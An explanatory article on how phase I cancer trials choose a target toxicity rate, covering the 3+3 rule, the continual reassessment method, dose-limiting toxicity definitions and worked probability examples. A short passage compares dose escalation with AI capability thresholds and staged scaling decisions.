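# Choosing the target toxicity rate in dose-escalation trials, and what an acceptable risk per step would mean for AI scaling

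## What is a target toxicity rate, and how does it steer a trial?

The target toxicity rate in a phase I cancer trial is the share of patients that investigators accept will have a serious side effect at the dose they are looking for. Phase I trials are the first to test a new drug or combination of drugs in people. Investigators set the rate before the first patient enters, usually between 20 and 33 percent, and use it to decide which dose later patients receive and which dose goes on to larger trials. Some statisticians call it the target toxicity level.

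A phase I cancer trial is meant to determine how much of a drug patients should get in later trials, which mostly handle the question of whether the drug works. Le Tourneau, Lee and Siu (2009), in *Dose Escalation Methods in Phase I Cancer Clinical Trials*, describe the typical trial as small and without a comparison group. The patients' cancers have progressed despite standard treatment, but the patients are still in fairly good general condition. They can have different kinds of cancer, but they need working organs because a patient with a failing liver or kidney may be more prone to serious toxicity.

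### Why the dose starts low and climbs

Investigators don't know how much of a new drug people can tolerate, so they choose the starting dose from animal data. Rubinstein and Simon describe the usual method in *Phase I Clinical Trial Design*. The dose that kills 10 percent of mice, measured per square metre of body surface, roughly predicts the highest dose that humans tolerate. The trial starts at one tenth of the mouse dose or one third of the dose that kills 10 percent of beagles, whichever is smaller. The second species matters because mouse data alone did not safely predict the human dose for about a fifth of some 90 drugs.

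From there the dose goes up in shrinking steps, traditionally by 100 percent, then 67, 50, 40 and 33 percent. Five such steps bring it to a little over nine times the starting dose, so the trial should be near its goal after five or six steps if the mice were a good guide, which they often are not.

The dose steps are a compromise. Raising doses quickly exposes patients to excessive toxicity, but raising them slowly leaves people with advancing cancer on doses too low to help them. Rubinstein and Simon call this the fundamental conflict in phase I trials.

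A trial's dose ladder is the ordered list of doses it may step through. *Dose escalation of tolinapant (ASTX660) in combination with standard radical chemoradiotherapy*, the protocol of a British trial in cervical cancer, has a ladder of 60, 90, 120, 150 and 180 mg. The first patients receive 90 mg, which leaves one lower dose to fall back on if 90 mg proves too toxic, and the dose may move only one rung at a time. *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* (Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, 2019) cites a review of 197 trials in which the median number of rungs was five and the range was two to twelve. At each rung the investigators treat a cohort, a small group of patients, commonly three, who receive the same dose before the next decision.

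### What counts as a serious side effect

Cancer trials grade side effects on a common scale, the US National Cancer Institute's *Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE)* (2025). Grade 1 is mild and needs no treatment. Grade 2 is moderate and may interfere with activities such as shopping or cooking. Grade 3 is severe but not immediately life-threatening. It may, for instance, put the patient in hospital or leave them unable to wash and dress without help. Grade 4 is life-threatening and needs urgent intervention, and grade 5 is death. The scale defines these grades for hundreds of conditions. For example, anemia becomes grade 3 when hemoglobin falls below 8 grams per decilitre or the patient needs a transfusion.

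A dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) is a side effect that the trial protocol defines as severe enough to count against raising the dose. It is usually a side effect of grade 3 or higher in the first treatment cycle, with exceptions that vary by trial. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* (Burnett, Mozgunov and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of the drug rViscumin in which a DLT was any grade 4 effect on the blood, or any grade 3 or 4 effect elsewhere, except nausea, vomiting and fever that doctors could quickly control.

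A target's strictness depends on these definitions. A target of 20 percent is stricter if a few days of severe vomiting count as a DLT than if they do not. In the rViscumin trial, the investigators reclassified the first DLT as a lesser event while the trial was running, and without that change they would have ended on a lower dose. The basic designs also record only whether a patient had a DLT, so a grade 3 event that resolves in a week counts as much as a grade 4 event that nearly kills the patient. DLT counts miss most late harm too. Le Tourneau and colleagues point out that most patients with advanced cancer do not stay in a phase I trial long enough for chronic or cumulative effects to show.

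### From the target to a dose

The maximum tolerated dose (MTD) is the dose whose DLT rate is closest to the target toxicity rate or, more cautiously, the highest dose whose rate does not exceed the target. The name can be misleading, because a fifth or a third of patients at that dose have a reaction that the protocol itself classes as unacceptable. According to Le Tourneau and colleagues, investigators in Europe and Japan have instead used "MTD" for the first dose that is too toxic, and recommend the dose one level below it.

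Suppose a trial has four doses and the investigators' current estimates of the DLT rates are 8, 17, 28 and 44 percent.

| Dose | Estimated DLT rate | Distance from a 20% target | Distance from a 30% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 12 points | 22 points |
| 2 | 17% | **3 points** | 13 points |
| 3 | 28% | 8 points | **2 points** |
| 4 | 44% | 24 points | 14 points |

With the same drug, patients and data, a target of 20 percent selects dose 2 and a target of 30 percent selects dose 3. The selected dose changes only because the investigators decided in advance to accept a different amount of harm.

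With so few dose levels, a change in the target may or may not change the dose chosen. In this example, every target between 22.5 and 36 percent leads to dose 3, so choosing 33 percent instead of 25 would make no difference, but choosing 20 percent would. At 25 percent, the two definitions of the MTD also give different doses. Dose 3 is closest to the target, but dose 2 is the highest that does not exceed it. Wheeler and colleagues note that the "closest" rule escalates faster but may overdose more people. The rViscumin trial had a target of 20 percent and settled on 5600 nanograms per kilogram, which had an estimated DLT rate of 16 percent. The next dose up had an estimated rate of 31 percent, so a 25 percent target would have led to the higher dose under the "closest" rule.

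The estimates have to come from somewhere. Under the 3+3 rule, which most phase I trials use, investigators count DLTs in cohorts of three and never state a target at all. The best-known method that does take a target as an input is the continual reassessment method (CRM). Before the trial, clinicians write down a guess of the DLT rate at each dose. A statistical model then ties these guesses together, so that evidence about one dose shifts the estimates for all the others. In the simplest version the estimated rate at a dose is

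*p*^exp(β),

where *p* is the clinicians' guess for that dose and β is a single number that the trial data adjust. At β = 0 the guesses stand as they were. If patients do better than expected, β rises and the whole curve drops: a dose with a guessed rate of 20 percent falls to 7 percent at β = 0.5, and climbs to 38 percent at β = −0.5. After each patient or cohort the investigators refit the curve to all the data so far and give the next patients the dose whose estimate is now closest to the target.

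*Experimental designs for phase I and phase I/II dose-finding studies* (O'Quigley and Zohar, 2006) follows a simulated trial with six doses and a target of 20 percent through these steps. The true DLT rates, which were not given to the model, were 3, 22, 45, 60, 80 and 95 percent, so dose 2 was the MTD. The first nine patients were treated in groups of three at doses 1, 2 and 3, and two patients had DLTs, both at dose 3. The model then estimated DLT rates of 14.9 percent at dose 2 and 31.6 percent at dose 3, so the tenth patient and all later patients received dose 2. When the trial ended at 16 patients, the estimated rate at dose 2 was 21.2 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 7 to 39 percent.

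That interval is wide, which matters whenever researchers report that a trial hit its target. The choice of target also directly affects individual patients. If the target had been 30 percent, the tenth patient would have received dose 3 after the same nine results, and the true risk of a DLT at that dose was 45 percent.

### Why the target is above zero

Trial designers aim for a dose at which a fifth or a third of patients suffer a severe reaction because they assume that a more toxic dose also works better. The assumption comes from the era of cytotoxic drugs, the classic chemotherapies that kill dividing cells. O'Quigley and Zohar write that without some toxicity there will be no efficacy, and that toxicity is commonly used as a stand-in for efficacy. On that assumption, a dose that harms no one is probably too weak to work. With a target of zero, the "closest" rule would select the lowest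 dose in the four-dose trial above, and the "not above" rule would leave no dose to recommend.

The assumption has been a fair working guide for cytotoxic drugs, but it is less reliable for targeted drugs, which act on a particular molecule in the tumour and may reach their full effect at a dose that causes little serious harm. Le Tourneau and colleagues list the first human trials of 25 cancer drugs that later won US approval. Toxicity ended dose escalation in all 14 trials of cytotoxic drugs, but in only five of the 11 trials of targeted drugs. Of the other six, four stopped based on measurements of the drug in the body, one based on evidence that the drug was blocking its target, and one for no stated reason. The imatinib trial tested 14 dose levels in 83 patients, and toxicity did not end the escalation.

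So a target toxicity rate is reasonable only where higher toxicity comes with more benefit. If the benefit levels off early, a trial that keeps raising the dose until it reaches a 25 percent toxicity rate will give patients no added benefit from the last few increases.

### Three risks in the same trial

Readers from outside the field, and some inside it, run together three quantities that can differ by a wide margin.

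The target toxicity rate refers to the share of patients harmed at the chosen dose. It would mean the same thing even if the investigators knew the dose-toxicity curve perfectly.

The chance that the next dose lies above the MTD reflects the investigators' uncertainty about the MTD. With perfect knowledge, it would be zero or one. A trial with a target of 20 percent can still have a far higher chance that the next dose exceeds the MTD. Rubinstein and Simon note that this chance is about 50 percent in the original CRM, which gives each patient the dose currently expected to match the target. Some later designs therefore set a separate limit on it, called an overdose bound.

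The chance that anyone is harmed in a trial depends mostly on how many people take part. If the estimates in the four-dose example are exactly right, and three patients receive dose 1 and fifteen receive dose 2, the chance that all eighteen escape a DLT is 0.92³ × 0.83¹⁵, or just under 5 percent. So this trial, with a target of 20 percent, has about a 95 percent chance of seriously harming at least one person, a risk that the investigators expect and design the trial around.

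A trial of the lung cancer drug ceritinib, which Burnett and colleagues describe, illustrates all three. Each new patient received the largest dose for which the estimated chance of a true DLT rate above 33 percent was less than 25 percent. At the dose finally chosen, 750 mg, that chance was 7.3 percent. Of the six patients who took 750 mg, one (17 percent) had a DLT. Across the whole trial, two of 19 patients did, so the event "someone is harmed" had happened. These figures measure different things, so it would be wrong to quote any one of them as "the risk of the trial".

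### Capability thresholds and scaling steps

Companies that build the most advanced AI systems also increase capability in stages without knowing exactly when their systems will become dangerous. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or regulator says that serious harm becomes possible without stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in nine of twelve company policies. One in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. A scaling step is one increase in AI capability between two safety decisions, such as a new training run or model generation. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused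 For Six Weeks* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes one such decision, to delay training the company's next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its makers intend. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* contrasts the 50 to 90 percent of development costs that drug makers spend on quality and safety with the low single-digit percentages at AI companies. AI scaling resembles dose escalation in its procedure. In both cases, people start from a level they believe to be safe, go up because they expect more benefit, and look for harm before going further. annawang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) proposes a fixed waiting period, starting at ten days, before a developer may use a substantially more capable model inside the company, much as trial investigators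 watch one cohort through its first treatment cycle before dosing the next.

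## Why are targets usually set between 20 and 33 percent?

The range is mostly a convention. In the late 1980s, statisticians needed a target rate for their methods, and they chose one that seemed to match what cancer doctors were already doing. Later investigators mostly stayed close to it. Some trial teams give reasons for their own target, and a few of those reasons are good, but they better explain why a trial's target is at the low or high end of the range than why the range runs from 20 to 33 percent.

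### Where the numbers came from

Investigators need to specify a share of patients because people react so differently to the same dose. One patient may feel almost nothing and another may die, and doctors cannot tell beforehand how a given patient will react. Storer (1989), in *Design and Analysis of Phase I Clinical Trials*, noted that protocols had rarely given the MTD a strict numerical definition, and he proposed treating it as a percentile. If every patient has a personal limit, a dose at which a serious side effect sets in, then the 33rd percentile is the dose that exceeds the limits of 33 percent of patients.

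Storer used the 33rd percentile throughout his paper because it seemed "closest to what is implicitly intended" in the protocols he knew. He did not count protocols or argue that a third of patients is the right share to harm. He also pointed out that nothing in the usual escalation rule makes it stop near the 33rd percentile, or near any other.

The habit of treating patients in threes may have helped one in three to seem natural. Under one of the alternative rules that Storer tested, investigators treat three patients, go up a dose if none of them has a serious reaction, repeat the dose if one does, and go down if two or three do. Over time the doses hover around the point where a step up and a step down are equally likely. If *p* is the DLT rate, that point is where

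(1 − *p*)³ = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³,

which gives a *p* of about 0.35. So a doctor who goes up on none, stays on one and backs off on two is acting as if the target were about a third, whether or not anyone has written the number down.

A year later, O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher (1990) introduced the CRM in *Continual reassessment method*, with the target as an input. They argued that the full shape of the dose-toxicity curve is of little interest in these trials. Investigators should instead look for the dose with "a given targeted toxicity level" and treat patients at the best current estimate of it, partly because that fits better with the ethics of ordinary medical care. This reasoning supports setting a target but leaves its value to the investigators, since it applies equally well to 5 percent or 50 percent.

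Babb, Rogatko and Zacks (1998), in *Cancer phase I clinical trials*, built a design to control the probability of overdosing. Tighiouart and Rogatko later stated that investigators set the target relatively high when the DLT is reversible or not fatal, and low when it is life-threatening. A trial team can use this principle to decide whether to raise or lower the target, but not to choose a starting value.

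### What trials use now

Descriptions of current practice differ slightly on the usual target. Wheeler and colleagues put it between 20 and 35 percent and mention trials that went as high as 40 percent. Thall, Garrett-Mayer and colleagues (2024), in *Current issues in dose-finding designs*, list 20, 25, 30 and 33 percent as typical. *Untenable dosing* (Frankel, Chung and colleagues, 2020) gives 25 percent as the most common target. *A new pragmatic design for dose escalation in phase 1 clinical trials* says that investigators often choose 30 percent.

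None of these is a count of the targets that trials used. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* (Li, Zhou and Yan, 2024) comes closest, with data from 256 cancer trials published between 2020 and 2022, but its range of 20 to 30 percent for CRM targets is a remark in the discussion, not a tally from the sample. About 74 percent of the trials used the 3+3 rule, and only about 10 percent used a model-based design such as the CRM. The evidence is therefore enough to establish that a custom exists among the minority of trials that state a target, but it does not show how many use each figure.

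The custom has also spread beyond cancer. *Obtaining the Optimal Dose in Alcohol Dependence Studies*, which aims to bring newer dose-finding methods to that field, lists 20, 25 and 33 percent as typical "acceptable" rates. Most people who seek treatment for alcohol dependence do not have an imminently fatal disease, so a range that developed in cancer chemotherapy needs a new justification there.

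The differences between the usual targets are smaller than the error of a typical trial. Storer simulated 5,000 trials of each of several designs to see how closely they estimated the dose with a 33 percent DLT rate. In the setting he considered most realistic, a design with little bias and 24 patients in its main stage put a quarter of its estimates on doses with a true DLT rate below 27 percent and another quarter on doses with a rate above 40 percent. A trial that targets 33 percent can therefore easily end at a dose with a true rate of 25 percent.

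Wheeler and colleagues describe an indifference interval, which is the range within which clinicians would be content for the true DLT rate at the MTD to fall. For a target of 25 percent, the interval might be 20 to 30 percent. Anyone who accepts that range has little reason to argue about whether the target should be 20, 25 or 30 percent.

Much lower targets are also hard to aim at in a small trial. If six patients take the same dose, the chance that none of them has a DLT is 74 percent when the true DLT rate is 5 percent, 53 percent when it is 10 percent, and 26 percent when it is 20 percent. Seeing no DLTs in six patients is therefore weak evidence about whether the rate is 5 or 10 percent. More than 40 percent of the trials that Li and colleagues reviewed had fewer than 20 patients, and even if 18 patients all took the same dose, a 5 percent rate would produce less than one DLT on average.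 Targets of 20 to 33 percent produce enough DLTs for a small trial to base dose decisions on. This makes them practical for investigators but doesn't give patients a reason to accept the harm.

### Four trials and their reasons

Wheeler and colleagues say the target should depend on the disease, the treatment, whether patients have other options, how fit they are, and which side effects are likely to count as DLTs. Four trials that state a target only partly fit the expected pattern, in which the sickest patients with the fewest alternatives get the highest targets.

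| Treatment and patients | Target | Reason given | Planned treatment | Estimated DLT rate at the chosen dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seliciclib, rheumatoid arthritis | 35% | Similar to the rate with existing arthritis drugs | 4 weeks | 35% (90% interval 18 to 52) |
| Homoharringtonine, advanced leukaemia | 33% | None | One 9-day course | 36% (95% interval 16 to 59) |
| Tolinapant with chemoradiotherapy, cervical cancer | 25% | Acceptable rate above an expected 5 to 15% | 7 weeks | Protocol only |
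| Vinblastine with nilotinib, children with brain tumours | 20% | Treatment has to stay tolerable for a long time | Up to 12 four-week cycles | 18% (95% interval 7 to 29) |

The trial with the highest target treated the patients in the least immediate danger. Seliciclib is a drug developed for cancer that also slows the growth of cells in inflamed joints. In *Targeting synovial fibroblast proliferation in rheumatoid arthritis (TRAFIC)*, Pratt, Siebert and colleagues (2021) gave it to 15 people whose arthritis was still active despite modern treatment. They chose a target of 35 percent because it was close to the toxicity rate of established arthritis drugs such as methotrexate.

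The 35 percent figure is reasonable because of how the trial defined a DLT. An event counted if the patient asked to withdraw because of it, or had a laboratory value past a set limit, and then stopped the drug. Most side effects of the drug were mild, and 20 of the non-serious ones contributed to DLTs. Two patients had serious events, a kidney injury at 600 mg and a liver injury at 400 mg, the dose the team eventually chose. So the 35 percent is mainly the rate at which patients stopped taking the capsules, occasionally because of a more serious injury.

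The target can vary widely with the definition of toxicity, even for the same treatment. *Application of the patient-reported outcomes continual reassessment method* describes a trial of pelvic radiotherapy for endometrial cancer that set two targets. The first was 20 percent for bowel or urinary effects that clinicians rated grade 3 or higher, and the second was 55 percent for bowel effects that patients gave one of the top two scores on a five-point scale. Someone who saw only the 55 percent target would badly misjudge how much harm the trial allows. The investigators took both rates from earlier trials of the same kind of radiotherapy, and they define the MTD as the lower of the two doses that the targets point to.

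Patients in a trial of the leukaemia drug homoharringtonine fit the expected pattern much better. *A phase I dose-finding and pharmacokinetic study of subcutaneous semisynthetic homoharringtonine (ssHHT)* (Lévy, Zohar and colleagues, 2006) describes the trial. Most of the patients had leukaemia that had returned or resisted chemotherapy, and half of all those treated died within about four months. The team defined the MTD as the dose at which 33 percent of patients have a DLT and gave no reason for the figure. Its definition of a DLT was lenient about the drug's main effect. Every patient's bone marrow stopped making enough blood cells, for a median of 31 days, but this counted as a DLT only if it was severe and lasted 40 days or more. The five DLTs ranged from a coma caused by very high blood sugar and a life-threatening fungal lung infection to a rash and scalp pain.

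The team did not explain its choice of target, and a lower one could have changed the result of this trial. The model's final estimates of the DLT rate were 12 percent for a daily dose of 1 mg per square metre, 17 percent for 3 mg and 36 percent for 5 mg, so any target between 14.5 and 26.5 percent would have led to 3 mg being selected. After the first six patients, the estimates were 19 percent for 3 mg and 39 percent for 5 mg. With a target of 20 or 25 percent, the next three patients would therefore have stayed at 3 mg instead of moving up. Yet both patients who went into complete remission had taken 5 mg, as had a third whose disease returned to a slower phase. Only three patients took 3 mg, so nobody can tell whether that dose would have worked as well.

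The tolinapant trial adds a new drug to the chemoradiotherapy used to cure newly diagnosed cervical cancer. Its protocol, *Dose escalation of tolinapant (ASTX660) in combination with standard radical chemoradiotherapy*, sets the target at 25 percent. The investigators expected 5 to 15 percent of patients to have DLTs from the existing treatment and considered 25 percent an acceptable rate above that, so the new drug could add 10 to 20 percentage points. They watch for DLTs for 12 weeks, longer than the usual single cycle, and will stop the trial if the estimated rate at the lowest dose reaches 35 percent.

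The reasoning is sensible but does not quite match the trial's rule for counting DLTs. An event is a DLT only if the investigators think that tolinapant definitely or probably caused it. If they could always identify the cause, no harm from radiotherapy and standard chemotherapy would count, and tolinapant alone could cause DLTs in 25 percent of patients, on top of the existing 5 to 15 percent. Doctors often can't separate the effects of treatments given together, so the actual allowance for tolinapant is probably between 10 and 25 percentage points.

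The lowest of the four targets, 20 percent, comes from a trial in children and young people (median age seven) with low-grade glioma, a slow-growing brain tumour that tends to come back. They needed a treatment they could take for up to a year. In *Phase I study of vinblastine in combination with nilotinib*, Vairy, Le Teuff and colleagues (2020) called their target conservative and justified it by the need for a tolerable long-term treatment. They also defined DLTs strictly, including a moderately low platelet count that lasted more than a week and any side effect of the drugs that made the child miss a substantial part of the planned dose.

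Of the 35 patients, 15 completed all 12 cycles, 18 stopped because the tumour grew, and two stopped because of toxicity. This is decent evidence that a cautious first-cycle target can lead to a dose that children tolerate for a year. But 35 patients spread over four dose levels are too few to show that a target of 25 or 30 percent would have been too high.

Two of the four teams compared the new drug with treatment that patients already accept. That looks like the soundest basis for a target, because other people can check it and because it gives a high target only where current treatment is already harsh. But if doctors have grown used to giving too much of the existing drugs, the target for the new drug will be too high as well.

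### Asking clinicians what they would do

A team with no comparable treatment to base a target on can try to infer one from its clinicians' decisions. Ezzalfani, Zohar and colleagues (2013), in *Dose-finding designs using a novel quasi-continuous endpoint for multiple toxicities*, describe how to do this without asking anyone to name an acceptable rate. They show clinicians imaginary cohorts, each with its own set of side effects, and ask whether the next patients should get a higher dose, the same dose or a lower one. They then rank the cohorts from least to most toxic and check that the answers go from raising the dose, to repeating it, to lowering it. The target is the average toxicity of the cohorts for which the clinicians would repeat the dose.

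Their example uses a toxicity score instead of a DLT rate. Each side effect has a weight that depends on its type and grade. A patient's score is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and the team divides it by 2.5 to keep it between 0 and 1. One expert wanted to repeat the dose for cohorts with average scores from 0.24 to 0.32, which led to a target of 0.28.

That target does not mean that 28 percent of patients would have a DLT, because the expert also took milder problems into account. The expert would have repeated the dose after a cohort in which one of the three patients had a DLT, and also after a cohort in which nobody had a DLT but two of the three patients each had three milder problems, in the kidneys, the nerves and the blood. A trial that counts only DLTs would record one in the first cohort and none in the second.

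The same method could produce an ordinary target toxicity rate, but the result would depend heavily on the size of the imaginary cohorts. With three patients, the only possible DLT rates are 0, 33, 67 and 100 percent, so any clinician who would repeat the dose only after exactly one DLT gets a target of 33 percent, however cautious they are. With ten patients, a clinician who would repeat the dose only after two or three DLTs gets a target of 25 percent, and one who would repeat it only after one gets 10 percent. A team that wants to learn what its clinicians accept should therefore ask about cohorts larger than the ones it plans to treat, and should ask more than one person.

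### The case for lower targets, or none

Many oncologists would prefer far less toxicity than the usual targets allow. Frankel and colleagues surveyed 78 oncologists, most of whom had led a phase I trial, and 87 percent preferred that severe toxicity occur in only 5 to 10 percent of patients. The survey also found that 58 percent believed standard outpatient treatments cause severe toxicity in the first cycle in no more than 10 percent of patients. A dose that meets a 25 percent target would cause it more than twice as often.

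Someone can hold both views, wanting a less toxic dose for routine care but accepting a more toxic one in a trial meant to find the highest tolerable dose. But this works only if the trial's MTD does not become the routine dose. In the conventional sequence that Thall and colleagues describe, investigators take the MTD straight into the next trial to test whether the drug works. Frankel and colleagues therefore want any team that uses a target to explain how that target relates to the dose the team will recommend.

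Their survey also raised a problem that a lower target would not fix. When given an example, 62 percent of the oncologists said they change which patients they select based on the toxicity seen so far. If doctors enrol fitter patients after a bad reaction, the DLT rate at a given dose falls even though the drug is the same. The trial then has no single rate to estimate, and the data cannot support the precision that an exact target implies.

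Frankel, Garrett-Mayer and Krailo (2022), in *Explicit underdose control based on toxicity*, go further and state that no clinical data support any target DLT rate. Such data would have to show, for instance, that patients do better on doses from trials that aimed at 25 percent than on doses from trials that aimed at 10. They report that Beat Neuenschwander, first author on the paper that introduced a leading alternative to the CRM, now prefers a range such as 0 to 15 percent, depending on the setting. They also cite an older tutorial that suggested 10 to 20 percent for drugs that patients take over many cycles. The critics are fewer than the number of papers might suggest, because Frankel also worked on the survey and Garrett-Mayer also worked on the 2024 paper with Thall.

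Trials with a 25 percent target often treat a band around it, such as 16 to 33 percent, as acceptable. Frankel, Garrett-Mayer and Krailo object partly to the lower limit, and ask whether 0 to 33 percent would be just as reasonable. Investigators would still refuse to go above 33 percent, but a dose that harms almost nobody would remain an option, and they could choose among the tolerable doses based on the drug's biological effect and how many cycles patients complete.

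Thall and colleagues show that a CRM trial with a target of 30 percent ranks a dose with a 40 percent toxicity rate above a dose with a 1 percent rate, because 40 is 10 points from the target and 1 is 29 points away. No patient would choose the more toxic dose unless it worked much better, which the trial assumes without checking.

The "not above" rule excludes the 40 percent dose, but investigators who follow it will still prefer a dose with a 29 percent toxicity rate to one with a 1 percent rate. Thall and colleagues add that such a trial will produce an MTD even for a useless drug, unless the lowest dose is already too toxic. If the drug is harmful and has no effect on the cancer, the recommended dose will injure the target share of patients without helping them. A drug that does neither harm nor good will be recommended at the highest dose in the trial.

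### Drugs that patients take for months

A first-cycle target suits a short course of chemotherapy much better than a daily pill. Postel-Vinay (2015), in *Redefining Dose-Limiting Toxicity*, traces the usual broad definition of a DLT, with its focus on the first cycle, to the development of conventional cytotoxic drugs. Patients take many newer cancer drugs for as long as the drugs hold the disease back. In routine care, lung cancer patients on a single immunotherapy drug stayed on treatment about twice as long as those on two-drug chemotherapy, according to Thall and colleagues. Thall and colleagues call it "disconnected from reality" to expect patients to continue for months or years at a dose that causes severe toxicity in 20 to 30 percent of people within the first cycle.

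The harm that comes after the first cycle is substantial. *Delayed adverse events in phase I trials* reports on 127 patients who had 17 DLTs over 420 cycles. Ten occurred in the first cycle and seven between the second and the sixth, after the official count had closed. That is about 8 DLTs per 100 first cycles and between 2 and 3 per 100 later ones.

As a rough illustration, suppose a trial picks a dose with a 25 percent DLT rate in the first cycle, and each later cycle carries three tenths of that risk, as in those trials. About half of the patients who stayed at the dose for six cycles would then have a DLT at some point. In practice, doctors would lower the dose or stop the drug for many of them. That would reduce the number of DLTs, but these patients would no longer receive the dose the trial recommended.

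Doctors sometimes correct the dose themselves. Capecitabine, a chemotherapy pill for breast and bowel cancers, won US approval in 1998 at 1250 mg per square metre twice a day. Thall and colleagues cite a survey published in 2022 in which 41 percent of the oncologists who prescribed it for breast or digestive cancers regularly started patients on less. In December 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) added a starting dose of 1000 mg to the label for metastatic breast cancer. The example shows that a dose can stay official long after doctors lose confidence in it, though it can't settle what the target should have been in the first trials.

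### What speaks for a stated number

People who favour explicit targets can accept much of this criticism and still want the target written down. Wheeler and colleagues argue that when investigators leave it unstated, the true risk at the MTD is often far from what clinicians would consider acceptable. A written target also lets people make precise objections, as these critics did. If an ethics committee or a patient representative objects to 25 percent and asks for 10, the statistician can change that one input and simulate the trial again.

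This answers the complaint that 25 percent is too high, but it is a weaker answer to Thall and colleagues' ranking problem. In a CRM trial with a target of 10 percent, a dose with a 15 percent toxicity rate would still rank above one with a 1 percent rate, although the worst mistakes of this kind would be less harmful. Investigators have to measure benefit along with harm to remove the problem, as Thall and colleagues recommend.

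Higher targets can still be appropriate when treatment may cure the patient. In the survey by Frankel and colleagues, 78 percent of the oncologists said that higher toxicity is acceptable in patients who are more likely to be cured. Frankel, Garrett-Mayer and Krailo also make an exception for short treatments that aim at a cure. Those patients endure the side effects for weeks rather than years, and too low a dose could deprive them of their best chance of surviving. A minimum toxicity rate can therefore protect them, provided that the drug works better at higher doses.

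The FDA has moved away from the MTD as the default goal. In 2021 it launched Project Optimus to reform how companies choose cancer doses. In guidance drafted in 2023 and finalised in 2024, it asks companies to justify a dose with all the available data, including milder side effects, and encourages them to compare doses in randomised trials. Practice has been slower to change. Thall and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the great majority of dose-finding trials still used conventional designs. For most teams that means the 3+3 rule, which has no stated target toxicity rate.

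## What toxicity rate does the 3+3 rule aim at?

On average, the 3+3 rule selects a dose at which between 15 and 30 percent of patients have a DLT. That range results from the counts in the rule, the drug's dose-toxicity curve, and the number and spacing of the doses on the ladder, and nobody chose it as a target. When nobody has stated a target, the average true DLT rate at the doses a rule selects is the rule's implicit target.

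### How the rule works

Investigators treat three patients at the lowest dose and wait for the first cycle to end. What they do next depends on how many of the three had a DLT:

- **None:** the next three patients receive the next dose up.
- **One:** three more patients receive the same dose. If none of them has a DLT, so that the count is one in six, the trial moves up. Otherwise escalation stops.
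- **Two or three:** escalation stops.

In the simplest version, the trial then ends and the dose below the one that failed becomes the MTD. *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics of various Phase I oncology designs* (Ananthakrishnan, Green and colleagues, 2016) calls this the escalation-only version. Its weakness is that only three people may have received the recommended dose.

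In the version with de-escalation, three more patients receive the dose below the failed one if only three have taken it. That dose becomes the MTD if at most one of the six has a DLT. If two or more do, the investigators go down another dose and test it in the same way. Rubinstein and Simon call a dose the "tentative MTD" until six patients have taken it.

If even the lowest dose is too toxic, investigators either try a fraction of it or close the trial, according to Hather and Mackey (2008) in *Some notable properties of the standard oncology phase I design*. They also point out that the rule produces an estimate of the MTD, but nobody has defined the quantity being estimated, so the MTD is whatever dose the procedure ends on.

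### The chance of moving up

Let *p* be the true DLT rate at a dose, and let *q* = 1 − *p* be the chance that a patient escapes a DLT. A trial can move up from that dose in two ways. All three patients may escape, which has probability *q*³. Or exactly one of the first three has a DLT, with probability 3*pq*², and then all of the next three escape, with probability *q*³. Together these give

chance of moving up = *q*³ + 3*pq*⁵.

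| True DLT rate | Moves up after 0 in 3 | Moves up after 1 in 6 | Total chance of moving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85.7% | 11.6% | 97.3% |
| 10% | 72.9% | 17.7% | 90.6% |
| 20% | 51.2% | 19.7% | 70.9% |
| 30% | 34.3% | 15.1% | 49.4% |
| 40% | 21.6% | 9.3% | 30.9% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 4.7% | 17.2% |
| 60% | 6.4% | 1.8% | 8.2% |

The chance of escalating past a dose falls gradually as its toxicity rate rises, with no sharp drop at any particular rate. A trial will stop at a dose that causes a DLT in one patient in ten about 9 percent of the time, and will go past a dose that causes one in four patients in ten about 31 percent of the time. Three patients are too few to distinguish toxicity rates much better than this. Rubinstein and Simon calculate that if none of three patients has a DLT, we can be 90 percent confident only that the true rate is below 55 percent.

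On average, the dose a 3+3 trial selects has a true toxicity rate below 30 percent, for two reasons. The trial works up from low doses and can stop too early at any of them, and when it stops, the investigators take the dose below. The chance of moving up is one half at a true rate just under 30 percent, so 30 percent would be roughly the right target for a procedure that kept stepping up and down around that rate, as one of the alternatives that Storer tested does.

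### Two ladders for the same drug

Suppose a ladder has five doses with true DLT rates of 5, 10, 20, 30 and 45 percent, and the investigators use the escalation-only version. If the trial passes all five doses, they select the top one. The dose with the 20 percent rate becomes the MTD when the trial passes the first three doses and stops at the fourth. The probability of that is

0.973 × 0.906 × 0.709 × (1 − 0.494) = 0.316.

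The other doses work the same way. Now suppose the investigators had put four extra doses between the original five, with true rates of 7.5, 15, 25 and 37.5 percent, and kept the drug, the patients and the rule the same.

| True DLT rate of the selected dose | Chance of selection, five doses | Chance of selection, nine doses |
|---|---|---|
| No dose selected | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 9.1% | 5.5% |
| 7.5% | – | 8.6% |
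| 10% | 25.7% | 15.5% |
| 15% | – | 19.7% |
| 20% | 31.6% | 19.2% |
| 25% | – | 14.6% |
| 30% | 23.7% | 9.2% |
| 37.5% | – | 3.8% |
| 45% | 7.2% | 1.2% |
| **Average true rate** | **19.7%** | **17.6%** |

These averages count a trial that selects no dose as a rate of zero. Leaving such trials out gives 20.2 and 18.1 percent.

The average falls by only two points, but the chance of recommending a dose that harms at least 30 percent of patients falls from 31 percent to 14 percent. An ethics committee would presumably want to know about this change, which would appear in the protocol only as a finer set of dose levels.

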